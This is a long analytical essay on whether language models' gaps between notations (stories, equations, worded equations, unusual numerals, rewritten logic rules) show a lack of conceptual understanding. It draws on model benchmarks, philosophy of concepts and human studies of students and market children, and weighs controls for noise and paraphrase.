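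On harder problems, the main difficulty is setting up the mathematics. *From Abstract to Contextual* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retold competition problems as stories without making the reasoning more complex. Scores fell by 13 points on average. GPT-5 fell from 90 to 83.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, a loss of two problems out of 30, and from 90 to 80 percent on the 2025 AIME, a loss of three. Cao and colleagues also checked whether models had extracted the right mathematical problem from the story. GPT-5 did so 81.4 percent of the time, and when it did, it reached the right answer 82.7 percent of the time. Across the 61 models, most errors came from extracting the wrong problem. The contrast with Cheng and colleagues is smaller than it looks, since many of these models do much of the arithmetic in long chains of thought.

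A second version, which replaces some of the given numbers with small puzzles, produced larger drops, of 20 points for proprietary models and 34 for open ones. The puzzles add steps, so this version isn't an equivalent form. The example that Cao and colleagues print is also flawed because its wording, read strictly, changes the answer. The original asks for triples of whole numbers up to and including 729, but the rewritten problem requires numbers "below" a threshold that works out to 729. Excluding 729 lowers the count from 885,735 to 873,422, so the requested last three digits change from 735 to 422.

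### Rewording the failed questions

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, tested the prediction about rewording. They gave four sets of word problems to five small models and collected the wrong answers. For each failed question, they found a question with similar grammar that the same model had solved, and had Llama 3 8B rewrite the failed question to follow the solved one's pattern. They then gave the rewritten question to the model that had failed the original.

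| Model | Correct at first on GSM8K (%) | Failures recovered | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 7B | 24.0 | 154 | 15 |
| Gemma 7B | 37.8 | 109 | 13 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.3 | 151 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4 | 103 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.5 | 57 | 28 |

Williamson and colleagues conclude that many errors come from sentence structure and "not from a lack of mathematical competence", but rewording fixed only 13 to 32 percent of the failures. The shares were smallest for the three weaker models, which is roughly what one would expect if a model has to be able to solve a problem before better wording can help.

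Even these percentages probably overstate the wording's effect. Williamson and colleagues reworded only the failed questions, so the scores could only rise. If they had also reworded the solved ones, some right answers would presumably have become wrong. They also didn't test ordinary paraphrases as a control, so the study doesn't show that copying the grammar of a solved question mattered, since any new wording might have corrected some answers.

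Rewriting a problem could also do part of the solver's work by removing irrelevant details or clarifying ambiguous wording. In one original, Rachel's parents want her to have fun, go to a circus in town, walk to the ticket booth and ask the price before the problem gives the price and the number of tickets. The new version keeps little besides the circus, the seven tickets and the price. The rewriter had to decide which details were irrelevant, and Llama 3 8B was much better at these problems than Gemma, Granite or Mistral. In another original, Will wants enough cupcakes for "each person" to have eight, and "each person" may or may not include Will. In the new version he gives each person eight, which makes it clearer that he isn't counting himself. An annotator found that all ten pairs they checked kept their meaning, but that is a small sample of more than 1,800 recovered answers.

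Williamson and colleagues also report that questions that models failed had higher scores for grammatical complexity, most clearly on GSM8K. Their score includes a count of content words, so long questions score high, and long questions usually need more steps to solve. The correlation can't show whether the models failed because of the grammar or the mathematics.

### Giving the calculation to a computer

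If arithmetic errors cause a notation gap, the gap should close when the model writes a program and a computer does the arithmetic. Nath and colleagues tested this with the story, equation and worded-equation forms of their 85 school algebra problems. Their five models, among them GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, had to reply either with only an answer or with Python code that a computer then ran.

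With bare answers, every model had a gap between its best and worst form, and models often solved a problem in one form and failed it in another. Nath and colleagues describe the differences in average accuracy as modest. Code changed the averages only slightly. Their effect sizes correspond to a difference of at most about 7 percentage points between code and bare answers for stories, 6 for equations and 3 for equations in words. (The statistics imply around 2,500 answers per form, three times what one pass through the problems would give. If those are repeated runs with the randomness turned off, they are close to copies of each other, and the significance tests overstate the evidence.)

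Using code also did not reliably close the gaps between forms, and Llama's gap widened. Many failures were now of a different kind. Some models broke the rules for presenting the code, some wrote code that crashed, and some wrote code that ran but gave the wrong answer. Most of Gemini's failures came from breaking the presentation rules, apparently because it kept adding prose around its code. A benchmark would mark all of these as wrong, although a stray sentence before a correct program is not evidence of whether a model understands algebra.

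In *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers in problems but kept the notation the same, so their results bear on the effect of letting a program do the arithmetic, not directly on gaps between notations. Accuracy fell on the changed problems, but it usually fell less when the models wrote programs. On GSM8K, writing programs reduced the drop from 19.5 to 13.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 24.7 to 14.5 for GPT-OSS 120B, and from 23.2 to 19.8 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

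Much of what remained may have little to do with reasoning. New numbers can turn a whole number of books into a fraction, which the solver then has to round. When Zhou and colleagues rounded such answers automatically, Llama's fall in a related run shrank from 14.4 to 7.6 points. About 8 percent of the changed GSM8K problems also had wrong answer keys, though Zhou and colleagues say removing them made only a modest difference. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found no advantage for code on 1,000 similar problems. A plain chain of thought held up slightly better than two methods that ran programs, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

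A calculator helps, but less than it would if arithmetic were the main obstacle. The remaining errors come from working out what to calculate or from the extra demands of writing code.

### Knowing what a numeral stands for

A model can misread even a single number. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) divides numeracy into two abilities. Representational grounding is mapping a numeral to its value, which includes treating 0.5, 1/2 and 50% as equal and 9.11 as less than 9.9. Procedural grounding is carrying out operations correctly, including on numbers longer than those seen in training. A model could have either ability without the other.

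Ni tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on 44 combinations of task and number format, and on GSM-Symbolic, which consists of GSM8K problems with altered numbers. Ni ran Gemini 3 at both a minimal and a high thinking setting.

| Model | Number tasks (%) | Number tasks, longer numbers (%) | Word problems (%) | Word problems with an added clause (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6 | 40.2 | 96.8 | 94.3 |
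| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2 | 50.0 | 75.7 | 85.5 |
| Gemini 3, minimal | 92.5 | 63.4 | 26.4 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 3, high | 86.4 | 85.0 | 78.2 | 56.3 |

All the models did better at mapping numerals to values than at carrying out procedures, by about 19 points on average and 27 on longer numbers. This gap doesn't show that reading numerals is easier in general, because the tasks differ in other ways. For example, guessing gets half of the comparisons between two numbers right but almost none of the products of long numbers. The effect of thinking is better evidence that the abilities are separate. On longer numbers, more thinking raised Gemini's procedural score by 28.7 points and its representational score by only 9.3. Ni's explanation is that a chain of thought gives a model space to carry digits and line up columns but can't change how the tokenizer split the numeral.

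The word-problem scores need more caution. An added clause makes a problem longer and should make it harder, yet Claude's score rose by almost ten points. Gemini with minimal thinking got 92.5 percent on the number tasks and 26.4 percent on grade-school word problems. Ni takes this to mean that a model can have numerical abilities and fail to use them in prose, which would suit the view well. But a fault in the prompt or in the extraction of answers could produce the same numbers, and Ni gives no sample sizes and doesn't explain Claude's improvement. (The paper's reference list also still contains a reminder to verify one entry's authors before submission.)

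### Whether translating is part of understanding

Ni counts the equivalence of 0.5, 1/2 and 50% as part of numeracy. By that definition, a model that can calculate with decimals but not with percentages has an incomplete grasp of number. Someone who thinks the notation gets in the way would say that the same model has the concept but is hindered by the percent sign. The strongest objection to this view is that if somebody has to translate the problem for the model first, some of what people ordinarily call understanding may belong to the translator.

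Larkin and Simon's example of a reader of Russian helps to show when the criticism works. The reader struggles with Russian in Roman letters, but a clerk who knows no Russian could use a table of letters to put the text back into Cyrillic. The clerk adds no knowledge of Russian, so that knowledge must be the reader's. A traveller who needs the text in English is different, because only someone who knows Russian can translate it.

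Replacing unfamiliar digits is clerical work, but turning a story about a bus into an equation takes mathematics, and so does finding the competition problem inside one of Cao and colleagues' stories. If a model fails at that step and succeeds on the finished equation, the critics have a good case that it lacks part of the concept. Rewording falls in between. Changing "bucks" to "dollars" takes no mathematics, but reducing a circus story to seven tickets and a price takes some.

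Defenders of this view have a good answer when the model translates the question itself. In Williamson and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3 8B rewrote questions it had failed and then solved 103 of them. It had a solved question to imitate but no other mathematical help. It had lacked the prompt to rewrite each question before solving it.

Whether that prompt matters depends on what "ideal conditions" may include. If competence allows for any amount of prompting, a model can count as having concepts that it seldom uses unprompted, but ruling out all prompting would mean that a student who solves the bus problem only after a teacher suggests writing an equation lacks the concept of speed. Most people would say that the student understands speed, though less well than a classmate who needed no suggestion.

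## The view that understanding comes in degrees, and the comparison with people

We treat understanding as a matter of degree when we say that one student understands speed less well than another. On this view, most solvers, human or artificial, fall somewhere between understanding a concept and understanding only one notation for it, so we don't have to choose between the two. The view draws on old philosophical problems about how people think of one thing in two ways, and on decades of experiments in which people solved a problem in one form and failed it in another.

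### One thing under two signs

Frege (1892), in *On Sense and Reference*, asked how a true statement of identity can be informative. "The morning star is the evening star" reports a discovery and "the morning star is the morning star" does not, although both names stand for Venus. He answered that a name has a sense as well as a reference, and that its sense is the way it presents the thing it stands for. In his example from geometry, the lines a, b and c connect the corners of a triangle to the midpoints of the opposite sides. "The point where a meets b" and "the point where b meets c" pick out the same point, but someone can understand both descriptions without knowing that.

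Frege told senses apart by asking whether a rational person could accept one statement and doubt the other. By that test, the bus story and its equation express different thoughts, and a solver who manages only one of them has grasped only that thought. This is equally true of competent people, so it isn't a sign of a defect, even though it resembles the claim that competence is tied to notation.

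Kripke (1979) made the problem harder in *A Puzzle about Belief*. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French, hears about a beautiful city called Londres, and says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours without translating, and says "London is not pretty". He still believes what he said about Londres and doesn't know that he lives there. Our ordinary ways of reporting beliefs give good grounds for saying that Pierre believes London is pretty, and good grounds for denying it. Kripke left the puzzle unsolved. Pierre could reason perfectly and never find the conflict, because he doesn't know that the two names refer to the same city.

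A solver that gives 62 for 27 + 35 and something else for the same sum in invented symbols is in a similar position. We can describe what it does in each notation, and there may be no further fact about whether it really knows the sum. But Pierre no longer has an excuse once somebody tells him that Londres is London. De Leeuw and colleagues gave their models a dictionary, so GPT-4o's mistakes in that experiment can't come from not knowing what the words meant.

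### What a thinker must be able to recombine

Other philosophers have proposed minimum requirements for having a concept. Evans (1982), in *The Varieties of Reference*, proposed the generality constraint. Someone who can think that a is F, and who knows what it is to be G, must also be able to think that a is G. For example, someone who can think that the bus is fast and the walk is slow must be able to think that the bus is slow, even though that is false. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, observed a related pattern in human psychology, which they called systematicity. People who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They took this as evidence that minds build thoughts from reusable parts, and doubted that neural networks could explain it without implementing a system that does the same.

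Neither demand involves notation, so a solver that can add any two numbers in ordinary digits but none in invented symbols may satisfy both, as long as its thoughts about numbers recombine freely. Failures within one notation are more damaging, and Llama 3.3 70B's consistent failures of commutativity in Yan and colleagues' test look like lapses of systematicity. But Evans, Fodor and Pylyshyn were concerned with whether someone can entertain a thought, and a person can entertain a sum and still get it wrong.

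How the constraint applies across notations depends on how many concepts the solver has. Suppose the solver can say whether 7 is prime, and the invented symbol Y stands for 7. If both signs express one concept for the solver, it must be able to think that Y is prime. If they express two, as "Londres" and "London" do for Pierre, it can fail to connect them without violating the constraint. The constraint doesn't determine how many concepts the solver has, so people who disagree about a notation gap will still disagree about how to count concepts. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the wider dispute over these systems to similar deep-seated disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

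### Students with stories and equations

Experiments on people show that in-between cases are common. Koedinger and Nathan gave American high-school students 18 minutes to solve eight problems without calculators. The problems were written as stories, equations in words or equations in symbols. In one story, a waiter multiplies his hourly wage by the six hours he worked, adds $66 in tips and finds he earned $81.90. The matching equation is x × 6 + 66 = 81.90, and the word equation describes the same calculation with "some number" in place of x. Nath and colleagues later used these three forms to test models. The table gives the percentage of the students' answers that were correct.

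| Form | 76 students | 171 students |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 66 | 70 |
| Equation in words | 62 | 61 |
| Equation | 43 | 42 |

Booth and Koedinger (2011) later replicated Koedinger and Nathan's finding that students do better on problems in words than on equations. The equation in words has no waiter or tips, so a familiar situation can't be the main reason for the difference. The students read English better than algebra. They added before multiplying, against the rules of algebra, in 4.9 percent of the equations and 0.3 percent of the verbal problems. They also chose better methods for stories. When the unknown came at the start, they worked backwards from the result in half of the stories but in only 13 percent of the equations. Working backwards gave the right answer 69 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for manipulating symbols.

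The situation did help with decimals. In the larger group, students solved 68 percent of the decimal stories, compared with 48 percent of the decimal equations written in words, partly because students thinking about money rarely added dollars to cents.

Koedinger and Nathan's distinction between two sources of difficulty also applies to models. Some differences in difficulty follow from the task. Finding the waiter's wage from his earnings can't be easier than finding his earnings from his wage, because it takes the same skills and also requires reversing the operations. Whether words or equations are harder depends on what the solver has practised, since each requires a reading skill that the other doesn't. Koedinger and Nathan expected the gap between words and equations to be smaller in countries such as Russia and Singapore, where pupils meet letters for unknowns earlier.

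The advantage of stories also reverses on harder problems. Koedinger, Alibali and Nathan (2008), in *Trade-Offs Between Grounded and Abstract Representations*, tested 153 students in college algebra courses.

| Equation | Correct as a story (%) | Correct as an equation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7x + 0.12 = 2.57 | 80 | 79 |
| 6x + 46 = 65.50 | 71 | 80 |
| (x − 64) ÷ 3 = 20.50 | 83 | 23 |
| x + (x + 6) = 38 | 54 | 71 |
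| x − 0.15x = 38.24 | 4 | 29 |
| 5.7x − 22 = 5.4x | 5 | 41 |

In the last three rows the unknown appears twice, so students can't just work backwards. The fifth row, for example, is about a pair of jeans that cost $38.24 after a 15 percent discount. These classes did well on the first two equations, but their scores fell sharply on the third, which had parentheses and a division sign, a layout that Koedinger and colleagues describe as rare in textbooks. Yet 83 percent solved the same problem when it was a story about a lottery prize. If a language model had those scores, people would accuse it of having memorized one type of equation.

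Better students still had gaps, but smaller ones. At Carnegie Mellon University, 65 undergraduates with high mathematics scores did 6 points better on the story versions of each of two simple problems, and 6 to 12 points better on the equation versions of the three hard ones.

### Markets, classrooms and probabilities

The best-known human example comes from Recife, Brazil. In *Mathematics in the streets and in schools*, Nunes (then publishing as Carraher), Carraher and Schliemann (1985) describe buying fruit from five children aged 9 to 15 and asking them what various purchases would cost. The children got 98.2 percent of 63 such problems right. When the researchers later gave them similar problems on paper, they got 73.7 percent of word problems and 36.8 percent of bare arithmetic problems right. One child worked out the price of four coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each by starting from the price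 of three, 105, and got 140. Given 35 × 4 on paper, the same child multiplied 4 by 5 to get 20, carried the 2, added it to the 3 before multiplying by 4, and wrote 200.

Five children is a very small sample, and a market differs from a test in more than notation. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all of them calculated effectively at work but had trouble with equally hard or easier sums in the abstract form that schools use. The study also included 471 children who went to nearby schools and had never sold anything. They did better on simple abstract sums, but only 1 percent of them solved a market problem that more than a third of the working children solved.

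These results support the claim that people's skill can be tied to the form in which a problem is presented. Both groups seem to know some arithmetic, but it would be odd to say that they know it fully and that the presentation merely got in the way, since the schoolchildren had used written methods for years and still couldn't price a purchase. The effect isn't universal. Koedinger and Nathan describe an earlier comparison in which Brazilian third graders did much better on story problems than on bare sums, while American third graders generally didn't, except with money and with multiples of 25, the value of a quarter in cents.

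Sometimes rewording a question is enough to change whether children can answer it. In another study that Koedinger and Nathan recount, nursery-school children saw five birds and three worms. When asked how many more birds than worms there were, 17 percent answered correctly, compared with 83 percent when asked how many birds wouldn't get a worm. The second question is easier to read, and it also suggests a method, which is to match birds with worms and count the birds left over.

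Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) compared two notations for chance in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*. In one problem, 1 percent of women have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80 percent of those who have it and 9.6 percent of those who don't. The question is how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. Stated in natural frequencies, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer, 8 of those 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the other 990. The answer is 8 out of 103, or about 7.8 percent. Sixty students at the University of Salzburg used a correct method for about 16 percent of such problems when they read probabilities and 46 percent when they read frequencies.

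This result is weaker evidence of hidden competence than it may seem. In the frequency version, the problem's writer has already multiplied the 1 percent by the 80 percent, and the reader only has to divide 8 by 8 + 95. The two versions have the same answer but require different amounts of work, as we would expect from Larkin and Simon's account. Students who succeed only with frequencies understand that the 95 false alarms matter, but they may not understand conditional probability in a form they could apply to a percentage in a newspaper.

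### Conversion as the test

Duval (2006), a French researcher in mathematics education, treats crossing between notations as the thing to be learned in *A Cognitive Analysis of Problems of Comprehension in a Learning of Mathematics*. Nobody can see or touch a number or a function, he argues, so people reach mathematical objects only through signs, and someone who knows only one kind of sign cannot tell the object from the sign. In his view, comprehension therefore requires coordinating at least two registers, his word for systems of representation such as ordinary language, algebra, geometric figures and graphs. Each register has its own ways of transforming what it expresses.

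Duval calls work within a register "treatment" and movement between registers "conversion." Solving x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6 is treatment, and getting that equation from the bus story is conversion. Some conversions can be done almost word by word, such as writing "points whose height is greater than their distance to the right" as y > x. Writing "points whose two coordinates have the same sign" as xy > 0 is less direct, because there is no reference to multiplication in the description. Direction also matters, since a student who can draw a line from its equation may be unable to recover the equation from the line.

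If Duval is right, comparing accuracy in two notations misses what matters. A solver could have one method for stories and an unrelated one for equations, show no notation gap, and still be unable to write an equation for a story. Koedinger and Nathan's students came close to this, since they used algebra on only about 5 percent of the stories that had the unknown at the start. Cao and colleagues' check of whether models had extracted the right mathematical problem from a story is nearer to what Duval wants, though it tests only the step from story to mathematics. Replacing Thai digits with ordinary ones wouldn't count, because that is only transcription.

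This standard is too strict as a minimum for any understanding. The child who got from 105 to 140 had a sound method that would work for other prices and other fruit, so it is hard to believe that the child had no understanding of multiplication. But the standard fits the human evidence well as a description of better understanding.

### What the degrees would measure

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues show why a single scale of understanding is hard to build. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores past measurements and scores 83 percent on a test. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², ignoring air resistance, and scores 76 percent. LOOK-UP understands falling objects better if understanding is a matter of performance on that test, but EQUATION does if it is a matter of what a system represents internally, because EQUATION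 represents how distance depends on time. Someone who cares only about performance can still prefer EQUATION by testing the programs on times that LOOK-UP has not stored.

Chen and colleagues call these ability-based and model-based accounts and define depth differently for each. On an ability-based account, deeper understanding is better or broader performance, so a notation gap directly means shallower understanding. On a model-based account, deeper understanding means having internal principles that are more basic, in the way that Newton's laws are more basic than Kepler's, which follow from them. A notation gap is then only a clue, since a model might have the right principle but be able to reach it from just one notation. One can also require a certain history, such as contact with the things being understood, or conscious experience, but neither matters much for equations and tables.

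They also ask whether the system that understands is a trained model, a model with tools and prompts, or a model and a person together. This removes some of the difficulty about hints. A model that solves the bus problem only when somebody suggests writing an equation may understand less alone than the two do together, and we don't need to choose one of these as the model's "real" level.

Degrees of understanding can be hard to rank because reliability, range of notations and need for help can all vary separately. Suppose one model solves 90 percent of a set of problems when they are written as equations and 10 percent when they are written as stories, while another solves half in each form. They have the same average, and neither obviously understands more. Saying that a model "understands to some degree" therefore rules out almost nothing until someone specifies which of these they mean.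 A profile of how well the model does in each notation is more informative, and testing another notation can show that it is wrong.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, offer a graded account based on what researchers have found inside models. They take understanding to be a matter of seeing connections, and distinguish three tiers:

- Conceptual understanding links different presentations of one thing. Claude 3 Sonnet has an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to descriptions in several languages and to pictures. It reaches its highest levels only for that bridge, and when researchers forced it far above its normal range, the model declared that it was the bridge.
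- State-of-the-world understanding links such features into facts and keeps track of changes. A small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello came to represent which discs were on which squares.
- Principled understanding replaces memorized cases with a compact procedure that generates them.

The example of the top tier is a small network that learned addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so that 55 + 71 = 13. It first memorized its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose suddenly to nearly 100 percent. When researchers disabled parts of the network at different stages, they found that the general procedure had been forming before the jump, alongside the memorized answers. The sudden rise in accuracy is therefore compatible with the view that understanding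 comes in degrees.

The network also shows that the higher tiers of understanding don't always build on the lower ones. It had a general principle for modular addition, but it couldn't recognize "fifty-five" as 55 because it had received every number in a single form. The depth of a principle is therefore separate from the number of notations that lead to it. The bridge feature, by contrast, responds to many presentations of the bridge but contains no principle.

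Beckmann and Queloz describe large models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run at the same time, from memorized text and shallow cues to general procedures. In studies of syllogisms, researchers found a mechanism that handles logical form correctly, but others that respond to content often override it. Models more readily accept a valid argument that apples are fruits than an equally valid one that some apples are institutions. If this is how models work, a new notation could flip an answer by changing which mechanism determines it, even though the model still has the better one. A correct answer also wouldn't show which mechanism produced it. Behavioural evidence of potemkin understanding raises the same worry.

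Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for matching internal states to beliefs, desires and intentions are too fragile to rely on without behavioural evidence. They focus more on belief and intention than on mathematical concepts, but the bridge example supports their argument. Researchers had good reason to call it a bridge feature partly because of what the model wrote when they increased the feature's activation.

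### The parity argument

People who can solve a problem in one notation can fail when it is written in another, and nobody concludes that they understand no algebra, so the same failure in a model shouldn't show that it understands none. This argument works against the premise that anyone who grasps a concept can apply it however the problem is written. Chen and colleagues cite the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation", which means measuring machines against an idealized human being. The premise is a clear case of this, because it requires a person who understands the algebra to solve the lottery equation as easily as the lottery story.

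Similar scores alone don't show that models understand a concept as people do. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can reproduce a human pattern by entirely different means. For instance, when people compare numbers, the size of the numbers and the distance between them affect performance in characteristic ways. Models show the same effects, but that doesn't establish that they have anything like a person's mental number line. A weakness that models share with people could also have a different cause in each.

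Lack of practice causes failures in both people and models. Students stumble over equations with an unusual layout, and models do worse with digits from rare scripts. Both can also do worse when a problem is told as a story. GPT-5 lost points when Cao and colleagues turned competition problems into stories, and college students did worse on story versions of the harder algebra problems. But some causes of failure differ. Koedinger and Nathan could identify students' mistakes from their written work. One student subtracted from both sides of the plus sign instead of both sides of the equals sign, a recognizable misreading of a rule. A model can be hampered by a tokenizer that splits an expression in an unhelpful place, which doesn't happen to students. Students can struggle to hold several quantities in mind while reading, a difficulty with no obvious counterpart in a model that has the whole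 text available.

For Beckmann and Queloz, the main difference is instead that people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many cases. People at their best do this, but the child who wrote 200 for 35 × 4 did not, despite having a better method for the same calculation.

It is more plausible that people learn notations from less exposure than models do. A student in a first algebra course has seen at most thousands of equations, while a large language model has trained on vastly more. If the two score the same, the student has made much better use of the evidence. But the students had been learning algebra for months and still solved well under half of the equations, and the schoolchildren in Kolkata and Delhi had years of lessons that didn't carry over to a market stall. Models can also use a notation that is new to them, as GPT-4o did with de Leeuw and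 colleagues' meaningless strings. A proper comparison would give people and models the same invented notation, the same instructions and the same amount of practice. Borah and colleagues' human scores don't provide this comparison, because they came from only two people and most of the puzzles used no new notation.

Students also seem better than models at noticing that they can't read something. Koedinger and Nathan found that students left 26 percent of the equations blank, against 8 percent of the verbal problems, which they took to mean that the students couldn't make sense of the symbols. GPT-4o attempted all of de Leeuw and colleagues' sums disguised as questions, although it got most of them wrong. Some of this difference comes from the tests. Students could leave a blank, but in the part of their experiment that didn't use code, Nath and colleagues allowed only a final answer and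 marked anything else as wrong, so a model would have gained nothing by saying it couldn't interpret the equation. The students also noticed only some of their difficulties. When they did attempt an equation, they made a conceptual error 28 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for stories.

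## Whether the gaps survive controls for noise, difficulty and unequal wording

A model's accuracy can differ between two equivalent forms for reasons that have little to do with notation. The model might answer differently if asked the same question again. One form may need a longer calculation. Rewriting the problem may have blurred or changed it, or the model may react to any change of wording. The grader may also reject correct answers more often in one form than in the other. If one of these explanations accounts for a gap, the gap supports none of the three views.

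### How much the rivals can explain

*Frame Evidence* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning over several pictures, shows that noise can look like a real effect. Scores for two wordings of its prompt at first differed by 25 points. When the researchers ran both wordings twice more on 36 items, one wording produced 37 correct answers out of 72 and the other produced 38.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes two sources of such noise. Prediction noise exists because a model can answer the same question differently from run to run. Data noise exists because a test contains one sample of questions out of many that it could have contained. The two add up:

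total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Running a test again measures only the prediction noise. Wang gives the example of two models that each get about half the questions right on a 164-question test. If only their total scores are compared, the difference has to be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the answers question by question lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same reasoning applies to comparing one model's results on two forms of a problem.

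Reruns also can't detect sensitivity to wording, because every run uses the same text. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, looked at experiments that change one detail of a prompt and attribute any change in the answer to that detail. On medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers when the patient's gender changed. It changed 14.1 percent when a program merely paraphrased one sentence. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, task and model, and 14 of them had effects larger than the variation between repeated runs. Twelve of those 14 were no longer significant when the comparison was with a paraphrase that changed about as many words. (The experiment used only 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed small real effects.)

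A control paraphrase should change as many words as the rewriting it is compared with, because a heavier paraphrase can change more answers by itself. On one question, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6 percent of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5 percent of the text, and 14 percent of its answers when a paraphrase altered 60 percent.

The noise floor is the rate at which a model's answers change when nothing relevant has changed. Rerunning the same prompt gives one estimate, and paraphrasing it usually gives a higher one.

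In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of paraphrase alone on 23 models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by an average of 7.72 points when synonyms replaced the original words, and by 1.64 points when only the grammar changed, for instance from active to passive. The synonym figure probably overstates the effect of harmless rewording. In the paper's example, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The original is the name of his theory, so a student who knew the theory well might hesitate over the replacement.

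In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues gave models the same questions with 12 versions of the instructions. Average accuracy on competition mathematics problems barely changed across versions. But when people graded GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 of those problems, only 68 percent had the same verdict under all 12 versions. A drop in average accuracy and a flip rate therefore need different baselines.

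Grading can create differences much larger than any of these. Hua and colleagues found that Gemma 2's accuracy on school science questions ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the 12 versions when a script scored the model by the probability it gave to each option. The standard deviation was 28 points with this method, but half a point when another language model judged the written answers. In Atta-Duncan's test of number formats, correcting the strict grader raised GPT-OSS 20B's score on problems in scientific notation from 1.7 to 98.8 percent.

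### Logic puzzles with rewritten rules

The logic puzzles of Liu and colleagues consist of facts, rules and a statement that the model has to label true, false or uncertain. In one puzzle, Aurora studies cinema and does not collect videodisks. Anyone who watches classics or studies cinema can appreciate film history. The last rule, slightly shortened, is "If Aurora collects discs or appreciates film history, she helps preserve films." It follows that she helps preserve films. The three laws change that rule as follows:

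| Law | Rewritten rule |
|---|---|
| Material implication | It is not the case that Aurora collects discs or appreciates film history, or she helps preserve films. |
| Double negation | If it is not the case that Aurora fails to either collect discs or appreciate film history, she helps preserve films. |
| De Morgan | If Aurora does not both fail to collect discs and fail to appreciate film history, she helps preserve films. |

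The formulas behind these sentences are equivalent, but the English is not always clear. In the material implication version, "it is not the case" should apply only to the words before the comma. If a reader applies it to the whole sentence, Aurora does none of the three things and the correct label becomes "false". A careful reader could rule this out, because the same reading of the puzzle's other rule would mean that nobody studies cinema, and Aurora does. In the double negation version, "fails to either" should mean that she does neither. A reader who takes it to mean that she fails to do at least one of the two will conclude that the rule requires both and, since she has no discs, will answer "uncertain". The De Morgan version is awkward but has only one reading.

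Liu and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next 80B on the original puzzles and on a mixed version that picks a law at random for each step. Accuracy fell by up to 20 points. Between 21.1 and 37.5 percent of the labels changed, depending on the model. When Qwen answered the same puzzles twice, only 2.6 percent of its labels changed, so its flips are not just variation between runs. (Liu and colleagues put the excess over reruns at roughly 20 points for every model. For the model with 37.5 percent that would imply a rerun rate of about 17 percent, so either the estimate is loose or one model is far less steady than Qwen.)

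The models may already have known the laws, since listing and explaining them in the prompt changed accuracy on the mixed puzzles only a little. Gemini's accuracy rose from 67.7 to 70.4 percent, and Qwen's fell from 66.9 to 66.1 percent.

A drop of 20 points is also much larger than what Kostić and colleagues found for synonyms. Their tasks and most of their models were different, so the comparison is rough, but ordinary sensitivity to wording probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Difficulty is harder to rule out, because a solver has to unpack two negations before using the rule about Aurora, and do something similar at every step of a longer puzzle.

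### What flips in both directions show

Liu and colleagues try to rule out difficulty by comparing rewritten versions of the puzzles with each other. Qwen labeled 19.2 percent of the puzzles differently in the mixed version than in the version that used only material implication, and 18.3 percent differently than in the version that used only double negation. They argue that if difficulty caused these changes, most would go from right to wrong. But between the mixed and material implication versions, o3 went from right to wrong on 12.5 percent of puzzles and from wrong to right on 10.8 percent. They conclude that the models fail to recognize logical equivalence.

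But nearly equal numbers of flips in each direction show only that o3 found those two versions about equally hard, and don't explain why models do worse on rewritten puzzles than on the originals. When a model does worse, more of its labels must flip from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The model with the largest drop lost 20 points, so the difference between the two must equal 20 percent of the puzzles. No model changed more than 37.5 percent of its labels, so at most 8.75 percent of the puzzles can have gone from wrong to right. Even at that limit, 28.75 percent went from right to wrong, more than three times as many. By Liu and colleagues' criterion, this imbalance suggests that the rewritten puzzles were harder for that model.

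The flips between equally hard versions still need an explanation. The models may fail to recognize that the two versions mean the same thing, or many of the puzzles may be so near the limit of the models' ability that almost any rewording changes some answers in each direction. Either would produce flips in both directions at far more than the rerun rate. To distinguish these explanations, Liu and colleagues would have needed a paraphrase that changes as many words but keeps the logical form, such as "Aurora helps preserve films whenever she collects discs or appreciates film history", but they didn't include one. The 12 effects that vanished in Yang and colleagues' study show that a rerun baseline can be misleading by itself, though medical judgements may be more sensitive to wording than deductions are.

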